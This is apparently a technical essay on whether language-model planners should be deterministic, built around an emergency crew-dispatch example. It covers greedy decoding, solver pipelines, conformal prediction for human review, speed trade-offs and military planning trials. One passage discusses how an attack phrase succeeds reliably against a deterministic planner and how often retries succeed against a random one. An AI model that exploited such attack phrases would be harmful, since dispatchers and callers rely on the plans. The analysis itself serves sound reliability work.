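Exact repetition is most useful for finding out what went wrong. One of the ten runs of the crew planner sent crew B to two incidents. If that error occurs in 10% of runs, an engineer needs 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing it again. With a deterministic planner, one attempt is enough, provided the office has kept the full request. The engineer can then change one sentence of the instructions and know that any difference in the plan comes from that change.

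However, a deterministic planner can produce the same invalid plan every time. Mandl and colleagues would instead let runs differ but set in advance the conditions a result must meet before anyone acts on it.

Rewording the request can also change a deterministic planner's plan. If listing the crews in a different order lowers the logit for "2" by 0.3 relative to "3", the planner at temperature 0 will switch crew B to incident 3 on every run. Emergencies rarely produce the same request twice, because the addresses, times and available crews change. A guarantee about identical requests therefore does not ensure that similar emergencies get similar plans.

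Greedy decoding also hides how close the choice was. Suppose the choice between two plans depends on a single token, and the model gives plan X a probability of 60% and plan Y 40%. Greedy decoding returns X every time, just as it would if the split were 99% to 1%. With random sampling, two runs would disagree 48% of the time, which would give the dispatcher a reason to look at both plans. The 60% is only how often the model would write plan X when sampled, which may be very different from the chance that X is the better plan. If X is right, greedy decoding raises the success rate on this request from 60% to 100%, but if Y is right, the rate falls from 40% to zero.

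Greedy decoding may not even return the plan that the model would write most often. Suppose random sampling would give these results:

| Plan | Probability |
|---|---|
| A1 B2 C3 | 31% |
| A1 B3 C2 | 29% |
| A2 B1 C3 | 40% |

The model sends crew A to incident 1 in 60% of runs, so greedy decoding starts with that assignment. It then sends crew B to incident 2, which produces a plan with a probability of only 31%.

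### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that operators should not make determinism their default aim. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and they believe that reducing these to one answer hides what the model can do and how it can fail. They report four kinds of evidence:

- On following instructions, one deterministic answer per prompt underestimated both the models' ability and their fragility. Models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the wording changed.
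- Some abilities appeared suddenly as models became larger when the researchers sampled many answers, but the effect vanished when they measured only greedy answers.
- Methods that compare several lines of reasoning became much less accurate. One such method samples many solutions and takes the most common answer, which is useless if all the solutions are identical.
- Rare dangerous answers appeared only when the researchers took many samples and varied the prompts. Determinism also made a successful attack work every time once someone had found it.

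Most of this evidence counts against greedy decoding or against testing a model with a single answer, and deterministic inference requires neither. An evaluator can run SGLang's deterministic mode at temperature 1 with seeds 1 to 100, get up to 100 different plans, and reproduce any of them later. Finding fragility to wording requires testing many wordings, which an evaluator can also do with a deterministic model.

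Joshi and colleagues want differences between answers to reflect the model's real uncertainty rather than rounding errors, and batch-invariant kernels with varied seeds provide that. They also accept that bit-for-bit repetition is very valuable for debugging and some audits.

Their point about attacks is harder to dismiss. If a caller found a phrase that brought a crew first, it would work every time on a deterministic planner. But random variation offers limited protection, because an attacker can often try again. A phrase that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. Engineers would also find it easier to reproduce and fix an attack that always works.

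An operator can therefore sample many plans when evaluating a planner, then set it to return the same plan each time it receives the same request in use. The evaluation still has to include this repeatable version, because its success rate may differ from the average over samples. A planner that fails in 1% of sampled runs on every request might, once made repeatable, always succeed on 99% of requests and always fail on the rest. The average would be the same, but retrying would no longer help with the requests that fail.

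## Can solvers, checks and repeated sampling contain the variation?

Conventional software can make a language-model planner much more reliable and remove some of the variation between runs, but rarely all of it. Runs usually still differ in how the model interprets the request, or in which of several acceptable plans the system uses.

### Translating the request for a solver

In one common design, the model turns the request into a formal problem and a solver finds the plan. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) writes the two steps as

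$$p \sim G(\cdot \mid x), \qquad e = S(p)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $G$ is the model, $p$ is the formal problem it writes, $S$ is the solver and $e$ is the solver's output. The symbol ~ means that $p$ is a random draw, so two runs may produce different problems. The solver always gives the same output for the same problem, so the translation is the only source of variation.

Suppose the dispatcher writes, "Get help to everyone as fast as possible." The model might translate this as minimising the total wait in one run, which gives A1 B2 C3, and as minimising the longest wait in another, which gives A2 B1 C3. The solver would solve both versions correctly, but crews A and B would swap incidents.

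Two translations with the same meaning can also lead to different plans if the best plans tie. A solver that keeps the first plan it finds would return A1 B2 C3 if the file lists the incidents as 1, 2, 3, but A1 B3 C2 if it lists them as 1, 3, 2. Software can prevent this by sorting the names first. A second criterion would also work, such as choosing the plan whose longest wait is shorter. The longest waits in these two plans are 8 and 9 minutes.

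Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PIP-LLM*, built a system of this kind for robot teams:

1. People write a PDDL domain that describes what the team can do, without naming any particular robot.
2. The model reads the instruction and writes the PDDL problem, including the objects and the goal.
3. A solver looks for a plan. One program checks the syntax of the problem and another checks the solution, and if either finds an error, the model tries again, within a set limit.
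4. Software works out which actions in the plan have to wait for others and which can happen at the same time.
5. For each action, an integer program, which here decides yes or no for each robot, selects robots with the necessary skills. It minimises the longest journey first and the total distance second.

The objective in step 5 is part of the software, so the model cannot switch between the longest journey and the total from one run to the next.

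In a household simulator, the GPT-4o version succeeded on 93% of the tasks that any robot could do, 87% of those that needed robots with different skills, and 68% of those with vague instructions. Without the checks in step 3, these rates fell to 68%, 43% and 32%. Replacing the integer program that handles allocation in step 5 with a language model did not change the success rates, but it made the longest journeys about a fifth longer.

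Shi and colleagues also ran ten warehouse tasks ten times each. Seven tasks succeeded every time, and the other three succeeded in 90%, 80% and 70% of runs. These were not exact repeats because the robots started in different places each time, but their positions probably did not cause the failures, since the formal problem the model writes does not mention robots. The two tasks with the lowest success rates had deliberate spelling mistakes in their instructions. In some runs, the model treated "prodcut3" as a new product instead of a misspelling of product 3.

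A solver can expose translation errors that make a problem invalid or unsolvable. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), missing objects, inconsistent use of the terms that describe a situation, and incomplete starting facts can all have this effect. But if the model writes a solvable problem with the wrong goal, the solver will return a plan without warning.

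Such errors can be very common. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on Planetarium, a test of translation into PDDL, models wrote correct syntax more than 96% of the time but captured the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time.

Newer models did much better on an easier task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) gave six models from 2025 a ready-made domain and asked them to write only the goal. The models were right on 92% to 96% of the 90 goals, and only one of their 540 answers had invalid syntax. Half of the goals were impossible to express in the domain, and the models were supposed to point this out, but in 18 of those 270 answers they wrote a formal goal anyway. Each model answered each question only once, so the test does not measure repeatability.

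### Checking and repairing the model's plan

In another design, the model proposes actions and conventional software rejects or repairs them. SCLPlan, built by Byrd and colleagues, first prompts the model for a formal goal and gives that goal to a solver. If the solver finds a complete plan, the robot follows it. If not, the model proposes the next action, and the solver checks whether that action is possible yet. For example, if the model proposes taking an apple out of a closed fridge, the solver can add a step to open it first.

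Byrd and colleagues tested repeatability on ten simulated household tasks, with ten runs of each. The table gives the mean success rate and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across the runs of one task, averaged over the ten tasks:

| Model | Model alone | With checks on each action | With checks and the solver's own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.16 | 0.32 ± 0.32 |
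| Llama 8B | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.32 ± 0.22 | 0.77 ± 0.39 |
| Llama 70B | 0.36 ± 0.24 | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 0.89 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 ± 0.39 | 0.78 ± 0.23 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.94 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

The two weakest models succeeded more often with help, but their results became less repeatable. Success varies most between runs when a model completes a task about half the time. Llama 3B was very consistent without help because it almost always failed, and its runs differed more once help let it succeed sometimes. The two GPT models improved enough to succeed every time.

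All five models date from 2024, and ten tasks is a small sample. The perfect scores also measure only whether the plans succeeded. GPT-4o's plans averaged 24.5 steps with the model alone, with a standard deviation of 6.7 steps, and 11.1 steps with the full system, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The standard deviation was smaller with the full system, but it rose from 27% to 41% of the average length.

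Across the 134 tasks from which the ten came, the solver found a complete plan for 94% when paired with GPT-4o, and supplied 77% of the actions. On 16 harder tasks, such as cooking an egg without a "cook" command, it found a complete plan only 1.6% of the time and supplied 6% of the actions. The system still succeeded on 94% of the harder tasks, but Byrd and colleagues did not measure repeatability there, where the model made most of the decisions.

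Some systems return the error to the model and ask it to try again, which adds another random draw. *GAVEL* (2026) tested this on long household tasks. Feedback raised the success rate from 22% to 55% for Qwen3-4B and from 41% to 76% for Qwen3-8B, but the models could still fail to repair errors correctly. GAVEL therefore uses software to make repairs that follow from the rules for each action, and asks the model again only about problems that require an understanding of the task.

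Repair makes the crew planner more reliable but only a little more repeatable. In the one invalid run out of ten, crew B had two incidents and crew C had none. A fixed rule could keep crew B at the first of its incidents and send crew C to the other, which gives A1 B2 C3. All ten plans would then be valid, but pairwise disagreement would fall only from 0.71 to 0.60, because repair leaves the nine plans that were already valid unchanged.

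### Having the model write the program once

A model can also write an allocation program in advance. Once people have tested the program, it makes every allocation without using the model again. For the three crews, the program would only have to compare six totals, and a programmer could check it in a few minutes.

The variation then comes from which program the model writes. Baek measured this by asking GPT-5.6 Sol for ten algorithms for each of ten types of inventory, queueing and product-selection problem. Three of the 100 algorithms failed to produce valid results. Most of the others performed similarly to those written for the same type of problem. For one type of product-selection problem, all nine valid algorithms earned the same average revenue to the precision reported. The largest difference was in a type of inventory problem with several levels of storage, where average costs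 varied by 6.8 percentage points.

Two programs with the same average response time could still send different crews to the same incident, so an office would have to choose one and keep it.

The office needs to test the program on cases that the model was not given when writing it. Baek ran the finished algorithms on 30 inventory problems with new values for demand, penalties and delivery times. GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithm beat the best conventional method on all 30. The algorithm from GPT-5.1, an older model, had average costs 98% higher than that method's.

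The type of problem also has to be narrow enough for one algorithm to handle well. When Baek asked for one algorithm to control every kind of queueing network in the study, that algorithm performed substantially worse than algorithms written for each kind. An office that handles both house fires and floods might need a program for each and a rule for deciding which to use.

A fixed program can use only the inputs it was designed to accept. If a caller reports that a bridge is closed, a person or a model has to convert the report into a longer travel time. If a language model does the conversion, the result can again vary from run to run, even though the program does not.

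### Choosing among several plans

An office can also run the planner several times and choose one of the plans. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of producing a good plan, the runs are independent, and a checker accepts every good plan and no bad ones. The success rate is then pass@k, the chance that at least one of the runs succeeds. With three runs, this is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. A majority vote is less effective, because more than half of the runs have to be good. The table assumes that all the good runs vote for the same plan:

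| Number of runs | Good plan with a checker | Good plan with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 94.2% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 98.0% |

Voting makes things worse if the model is usually wrong. If 60% of runs produce the same bad plan, a vote among nine runs will choose it 73% of the time.

The gains are also smaller if errors recur on the same requests. In the operations research test by Li, Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 27% of its runs. If every run had independently had that chance of passing, at least one of three would have passed on 61% of the tasks, but the actual figure was 44%. Identifying the passing runs also required the test's hidden checker, which a dispatcher would not have.

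In the telephone-triage test of GPT-5.2, all ten runs were wrong in 12 of the 50 cases, so neither a vote nor a perfect checker could have selected a correct answer in those cases.

Two requests may get different plans even when repeated sampling almost guarantees that each gets a good one. Suppose the crew planner's true probabilities match the shares in its ten runs: 50% for A1 B2 C3, 30% for A1 B3 C2, and 10% each for the 19-minute plan and the invalid one.

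| Method | Chance of a valid 18-minute plan | Chance that two requests get different plans |
|---|---|---|
| Use one run | 80% | 64% |
| Take three runs and keep the first 18-minute plan | 99.2% | 48% |
| Take three runs and prefer the 18-minute plan with the shorter longest wait | 99.2% | 22% |

The 64% is lower than the 0.71 calculated from the ten runs because the 0.71 includes a correction for the small sample. With ten runs per request and the same tie-breaking rule, the chance of different plans would fall to about 0.2%. For three crews, however, having a solver compare all six assignments would be simpler. Sampling is more useful when a plan is hard to find but easy to check.

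Adding more agents to discuss or review a plan has a theoretical limit. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, describe the information available to a decision maker by the lowest average loss it allows:

$$V(H) = \inf_{\delta} E\left[\ell(\delta(H), Y)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the information, $Y$ is the right answer, $\delta$ is a rule for making a decision from the information, and $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong decision. If one agent reads $H$ and passes on a message $M$ without learning anything else about $Y$, then $V(M) \ge V(H)$. This is because each possible decision has an expected loss given $H$, and any choice based on $M$ gives an average of those losses, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

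A planner, a critic and a reviewer that all read the same request therefore cannot outperform an ideal decision maker that reads it, and neither can a vote among runs. But a real model is not ideal, so voting or review can still bring it closer to that limit, as when a vote among three runs raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%.

For the same reason, a checker that adds up the travel times can help even though they are already in the request, because the model sometimes adds them wrongly. By contrast, a radio call revealing that crew B has a flat tyre provides new information, which could improve even an ideal decision maker's plan.

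### Asking a person when the model is unsure

Ao and colleagues also derive a rule for human review. The system should send a decision to a person when the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the expected loss from review, including delay and the reviewer's mistakes. The rule requires a trustworthy estimate of the system's uncertainty, which a model's raw confidence scores do not provide.

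Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction*, use past cases to decide when robots should ask for help. Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of options that includes the right one with a chosen probability. It works as follows:

1. People collect example tasks and write the correct plan for each.
2. For each task, the model scores the correct decision at every step. The system records the lowest of these scores, since that is the step where the model was least sure of the right decision.
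3. The system sets a cutoff low enough that the chosen share of the recorded scores is above it, with a small correction for the number of examples.
4. On a new task, the model scores every available action for one robot at a time, and the system keeps all those above the cutoff.
5. If only one action remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, the robots can try choosing in a different order, and if that does not help, a person chooses from the remaining actions.

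Suppose the cutoff is 0.3 and the model gives a score of 0.55 to sending crew B to incident 2 and 0.45 to sending it to incident 3. Both are above the cutoff, so the system asks the dispatcher. If the cutoff were 0.5, it would send crew B to incident 2 without asking.

Wang and colleagues prove that the team will complete at least the chosen share of its tasks if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples, the robots carry out their actions without error, and the human helpers choose correctly. The first condition could fail in a disaster, when the calls may be unlike those from ordinary weeks. Wang and colleagues mention a version of the method that tolerates limited differences between the examples and the new tasks.

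The guarantee is also an average over all tasks. If 90% of calls are routine, a planner could be right 90% of the time overall while being right on 95% of routine calls and only 45% of unusual ones. The basic guarantee also averages over possible sets of examples, so the success rate with a particular set may be lower than the chosen rate. Another version provides a guarantee for a fixed set.

Stricter targets require more examples, each with a known correct plan. For a success rate of $1-\alpha$, the method needs at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ examples, which is 9 for 90%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

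The model scores every option instead of sampling one, so random sampling does not affect the choice. Rounding errors could still move a score across the cutoff, so the system might act on one run and ask for help on the next. The person it asks might also choose differently on another day.

### Confining the variation

Mandl and colleagues accept that runs will differ and propose controlling when the differences can take effect. The model can try different approaches inside a "controlled variation space", but its results remain provisional until they pass a check. People decide in advance which properties matter and what conditions the result must meet, and the model cannot change either during the run. The system also records the starting information, the model's actions and the results of the check.

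The main example is a programming agent that has to make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers. In two of three hypothetical runs, the agent writes different code that passes every test, so either result is acceptable. In the third, it uses an outside software library that is not on the approved list, so the check rejects the result. The requirement does not specify whether account numbers may contain lowercase letters, so one program could accept them and another reject them, and both would pass.

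The crew planner has the same gap. If the check requires a valid plan with the lowest total, it will accept either 18-minute plan, and chance will still determine which caller waits longer. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that another run may produce a different acceptable result. They suggest tightening the conditions, moving more decisions into fixed rules, comparing several runs or adding human review.

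How much freedom the model should have depends on how easily people can check its result and undo its effects:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Give the model wide freedom and accept results automatically | Accept results, then review some or all of them later |
| Irreversible | Give the model little freedom and check strictly before acting | Require human approval, or do not use a model during operation |

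In a dispatch office, software can easily check that each incident has one crew, but checking whether the plan puts the right patient first is much harder. A crew that has driven ten minutes in the wrong direction cannot recover the time, so the plan has to be checked before anyone acts on it. If the planner radios crew A while still working on the rest of the plan, a later rejection may be too late.

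Mandl and colleagues have not tested the proposal, but they cite an experiment by Dhage on repeated agent runs in regulated tasks. Restricting the order of steps, forcing the choice of tool and checking the output had mixed effects on reproducibility. Adding a check of the plan's structure, before the agent used any tools, removed the remaining variation in most configurations.

### Who checks the constraints?

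Suppose the caller at incident 3 is in a river and only crew B has a boat. The solver will return A1 B2 C3 every time if its input doesn't include boats. A checker that tests for one crew per incident will accept this plan, even if it also requires the lowest total. A language model given the word "river" might account for the need for a boat, but perhaps only on some runs, so the solver would be more repeatable than the model but also more dangerous.

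All these designs depend on people for some of the constraints. In PIP-LLM, people write the domain in advance, and Shi and colleagues note that writing it is still very difficult for language models. Its solver works on the problem the model wrote, so it cannot detect whether the model misunderstood the request. In SCLPlan, a human expert defined the conditions and effects of each action. Baek gave the model an exact mathematical problem and deliberately did not test whether it could formulate one from a real situation. In conformal prediction, an error in the example plans would affect the cutoff, and the guarantee would then apply to the wrong standard of success.

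Software cannot easily take over this job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the difficulty as circular, because a program that has to prove a formal description has the right meaning needs another one that is already correct.

Comparing several translations of the same request can help. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a method for logical reasoning problems, starts from the observation that many translations look plausible but only a few are faithful to the text. The model first uses random sampling to draft several plain-language checklists of the objects and constraints, then writes a formal problem from each at temperature 0. Sampling the formal problems directly can produce many more errors in the code.

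*Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests using a program called a model checker to compare two translations by searching for a situation that satisfies one but not the other. If one translation minimises the total wait and the other minimises the longest wait, software could show the dispatcher A1 B2 C3 and A2 B1 C3 and ask which is better. The dispatcher could answer without reading any formal language, and the variation between runs would have revealed an ambiguity in the request. But if every translation leaves out the boat, comparing them will not reveal the omission, and only someone who knows what a river rescue requires will notice it.

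## How does plan quality trade against speed?

A quick plan can help people more than a slightly better one that takes longer, because everyone waits until the plan is ready. How much quality is worth giving up depends on how many people are waiting and how long the better plan would take. The three-crew example has no such trade-off if the travel times are already in a table, because a solver finds the best plan immediately. A language model saves time mainly when the problem arrives as text, such as notes from callers, or keeps changing.

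### Stating, finding and checking

The time between the last call and the first crew leaving has three parts:

- **Stating the problem.** Someone or some program puts the incidents, crews, travel times and constraints into a form the planner can use.
- **Finding a plan.** A solver can compare the six possible assignments in far less than a second. A language model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer might need about 40 seconds.
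- **Checking the plan.** Software can check simple rules almost instantly, but a person may need a minute or more.

Published comparisons often measure only the time to find a plan, which favours whichever planner needed the most preparation.

Suppose a dispatcher has notes from three phone calls and would need two minutes to type them into a form for the solver. A language model can use the notes as written, along with later reports that the form has no field for, such as a closed bridge. But many changes, such as vehicle positions, arrive as data, so a solver can update its plan every second without anyone typing.

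### What a minute of delay costs

It makes sense to spend longer planning only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the delay. If $n$ incidents are waiting and all minutes count equally, this means

$$G > n \, d$$

where $G$ is the expected reduction in total waiting and $d$ is the extra planning time. With three incidents, each extra minute adds three minutes of total waiting.

The nine valid plans from the crew planner averaged 18.11 minutes in total, and the best possible total is 18. Removing this loss would save 0.11 minutes, which justifies 0.11/3 minutes of extra planning, or about two seconds. Running the model again just to look for a shorter total would take far longer than that.

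Invalid plans add much more waiting. Suppose the dispatcher finds out late that crew B has two incidents, which adds 30 minutes of total waiting. Preventing a 10% chance of this mistake saves three minutes on average. If each minute of checking adds three minutes of total waiting, that justifies up to a minute of checking. A two-minute check by a person would add more waiting than it saved, unless it also caught other serious errors.

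The one-minute limit assumes a replacement plan takes no time to write. If the model needs another 40 seconds to write one, catching the error saves 28 minutes instead of 30, and the limit falls to 56 seconds.

The table below applies the same figures to the whole process. It assumes two minutes of typing for the solver, 40 seconds for the model to read the notes and write a plan, and an instant software check that catches every invalid plan. Each entry is the expected total waiting beyond the best plan's 18 minutes.

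| | Travel table already exists | Problem arrives as text |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 0 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Model, no check | 5.1 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Model, software check | 2.3 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The unchecked model only just beats the solver when the problem arrives as text, and it would lose if an invalid plan added 40 minutes instead of 30. Adding the software check saves another 2.8 minutes. The model could also fill in only the travel table, perhaps in 15 seconds, and leave the planning to the solver. That would add only 0.75 minutes, plus any time lost to the model's translation errors.

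The rule also applies to the delay from deterministic serving. At the speeds that Zhao and colleagues measured on one busy server, batch-invariant kernels would add 138 seconds to a 2,000-token plan, or 6.9 minutes over three incidents. Their own system, CoRun, would add 26 seconds per plan, or 1.3 minutes over three incidents.

When there are more incidents, each minute of planning delay adds more total waiting time, but a better plan also saves more. If a better plan shortens every wait by 5% and the average wait is 6 minutes, it justifies up to 18 seconds of extra planning, whether three people are waiting or 300. If nobody is waiting, as when a depot plans tomorrow's deliveries overnight, the delay does no harm and a solver can run for hours.

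In practice, a minute of delay matters more for some incidents than for others. If the patient at incident 1 is in cardiac arrest and the dispatcher gives that wait ten times the weight of the others, each minute of delay adds 12 weighted minutes instead of 3. If the 30-minute delay from an invalid plan would fall on one of the other incidents, the longest check worth running drops from a minute to 15 seconds.

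The dispatcher can also act on part of a plan. Both 18-minute plans send crew A to incident 1, so crew A could leave while the planner is still assigning crews B and C. Each further minute of planning would then add two minutes of total waiting instead of three. But sending crew A early rules out the 19-minute plan, the only one in which nobody waits more than 7 minutes.

### Military trials

Military staff face the same trade-off when they draw up courses of action, their term for candidate plans. In an early experiment, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) had GPT-4 plan a battle in a military version of the game StarCraft II. The model received the mission, the terrain and a list of units, then gave each unit one order for the whole battle. It wrote a plan in seconds, or in a few minutes if a commander commented on drafts.

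The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert on average. GPT-4's plans also lost more friendly units than the expert did, though the expert could give new orders throughout the battle. Some of the planning also came from the human comments, one of which specified which bridge the scout should hold and how to divide most of the other units.

The scores also varied from plan to plan. Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Because the game is mostly deterministic, they attribute the spread to differences between the plans. The spread narrowed as the model received more human comments.

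The model takes a few seconds to plan, while an earlier system needed 112,000 simulated battles for training. But that training takes place before the mission, so the figures do not show which system plans faster once a mission begins.

The US Air Force has since run larger trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, six companies and a military team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people did, and had accuracy "on par with human performance".

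Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three options in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, which relays an account by the news site Breaking Defense. But he said that not all the machine plans were fully viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

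Militarnyi's figure of "roughly 400 times faster" compares the time per option, which was 320 seconds for people and 0.8 seconds for the tools. The tools produced their complete set of options 120 times sooner than people did.

Extra options help only if someone can sort through them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reviewing the options for one problem at ten seconds each would take a person 50 minutes. The department also reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, about 90 of 300 options would be invalid, and a hurried reviewer could easily miss subtle errors.

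DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Henley also quotes an official who called the machines "up to 90% faster", although going from 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95%.

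On these figures, the tools' advantage comes mostly from speed. If planners start again whenever a plan proves unworkable, people average about 40 minutes for each viable plan (19/0.48), and the best tool averages about one. Even a tool that produced viable plans only 48% of the time would need about two minutes. These averages assume that someone spots a bad plan immediately. If each check takes ten minutes, the averages become 60 minutes for people and 11 for the best tool, so its advantage falls from nearly fortyfold to about fivefold.

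The human planners also worked under difficult conditions. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, says the Air Force deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They were given about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand and often forgot or misremembered it.

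The company with the best tool had prepared the same material thoroughly. Ohlund said it had "normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages. This work was part of stating the problem, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how long it took. If a real crisis produced new documents, someone might have to repeat it while people waited.

The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and neither account gives results for the others. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The one error that Claude described from DASH-2 involved the weather, so DASH-3 may have been less likely to expose mistakes of that kind.

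Neither account of DASH-3 reports whether a tool produced the same plan when given the same problem twice, how judges decided that a plan was viable, or whether the best tool used a language model. Henley discusses language models only in general terms, as a possible source of invented information. Ohlund said his team had not observed any invented information. The trial is good evidence that software can plan much faster than people facing unfamiliar problems, but weak evidence about language-model planners.

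Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing a plan that crews can carry out. If the other 12 steps took an hour in total, cutting this step from 19 minutes to 1 minute would shorten the whole process by less than a quarter.

The Air Force continued these tests in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a July battle-management experiment, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports on another DASH trial in September.

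### Models that write the plan themselves

DASH compared machines with people, but a dispatch office also needs to know how a language model compares with a solver. Solvers easily outperform language models on problems with a known exact method. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) asked two models to divide a fixed amount of power among radio channels so that the channels carried as much data as possible. A short program can solve this exactly by sorting the channels, typically in milliseconds, while the models usually took seconds for each attempt.

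The models' answers also became less reliable as the problem grew. With one attempt, o4-mini gave valid answers about half the time at 90 channels. Gemini 3 Flash did so more than half the time up to 170 channels, but it found no optimal answers at 190 or more. Some answers slightly exceeded the power budget, and on larger problems the models often returned the wrong number of values.

Feedback helped considerably. With up to five attempts, Gemini 3 Flash gave a valid answer more than 90% of the time at 200 channels. However, the test used the solver's result to decide when an answer was good enough to stop, and an office that already had that result would not need the model's answer.

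Both models are lighter versions that their makers offer for speed and low cost, and they had to give the numbers directly rather than write a program. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models can do with a programming tool.

Kaitha and Yu (2025), in *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation*, studied a problem closer to crew dispatch. Claude Sonnet 4 assigned 36 tasks to three simulated robots, with a 76% success rate. Two methods that learn by trial and error, Q-learning and a deep Q-network, achieved 73% and 77%. One percentage point of 36 tasks is about a third of a task.

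Those methods are a weak test of the model because the problem is easy to solve exactly. Kaitha and Yu supplied each robot's chance of success for each type of work, such as 90% for the light robot on careful tasks and 50% for the heavy one. To maximise success, a program only has to pick the robot with the best chance for each task. Even if each robot may take at most 12 tasks, a standard solver can find the best allocation almost instantly. The study also used household actions, such as slicing and pouring, in place of construction work.

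The model took 149 seconds to allocate all 36 tasks, or about four seconds each. That was 86% less time than the household-robot system SMART-LLM needed, but SMART-LLM does more than allocate tasks. Assuming that SMART-LLM spent a third of its time on allocation, Kaitha and Yu estimate that the saving on that step alone was 59%. They timed only language-model systems, so their results do not show how much time a solver would have saved.

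A plan with a high success rate can also be slow. In one version of the test, the medium robot was good at everything, and the model gave it 34 of the 36 tasks. The success rate rose to 88%, but if the tasks take equal time and the robots work in parallel, this allocation takes almost three times as long as an even split.

Special training can make a language model much more competitive. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on solved routing, scheduling and network problems. It wrote eight answers to each new problem, and software kept the best valid one. This took about ten seconds on average. They gave Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, about 11 seconds. The table shows how much worse each method's answers were than those of a reference solver, on average:

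| Problem | Specialist program | Gurobi | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour of a set of cities | 0.00% | 1.82% | 1.07% |
| Delivery routes with limited vehicle capacity | −0.19% | 35.09% | 4.53% |
| Best set of stops within a distance limit | 1.60% | 21.96% | 1.85% |
| Jobs that visit machines in the same order | 0.00% | 0.46% | 1.03% |
| Jobs that visit machines in different orders | not given | 2.45% | 8.20% |

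The trained model beat Gurobi on the three routing problems and lost to it on the two scheduling problems. It never beat the specialist programs, but the reference answers are biased towards them because Jiang and colleagues used such programs to produce the model's training examples. An office that plans delivery routes every day would do better with a specialist program than with the trained model or Gurobi.

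The timings are not fully comparable. The trained model ran on an expensive H100 graphics processor, and its ten seconds exclude training, which took about 65 hours for one of the scheduling problems. Jiang and colleagues timed other companies' models over the internet, where speed depends partly on the provider's hardware. They ran each language-model experiment three times and reported the best result, which hides the run-to-run variation users would see.

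A few extra seconds of planning can be worthwhile when an invalid plan would waste much more time. In tests on the delivery problem, a single answer took 6.9 seconds and was valid 80% of the time. Choosing the best of eight took 11.3 seconds and always gave a valid plan. If three people were waiting and an invalid plan wasted 30 minutes, the extra 4.4 seconds would add 13.2 seconds of total waiting but save six minutes on average.

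### Models that write a program

A model can also write a program that finds the plan, with or without a solver. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on writing Gurobi programs for 561 optimisation tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, with 91% of its answers correct, followed by GPT-5.5 with 80%.

When programs written by language models gave correct answers, Gurobi solved them in about half to two-thirds of the time it needed for an ordinary program for the same task, but took 1.5 to 2 times as long as with a program that used an expert technique. The way a program describes a problem can greatly affect speed. In one task, many production units shared a pool of labour. GPT-5.5 described each unit's activity separately, whereas the expert version put a single price on labour. Both gave the same optimal value, but Gurobi took 236 times as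 long with GPT-5.5's version.

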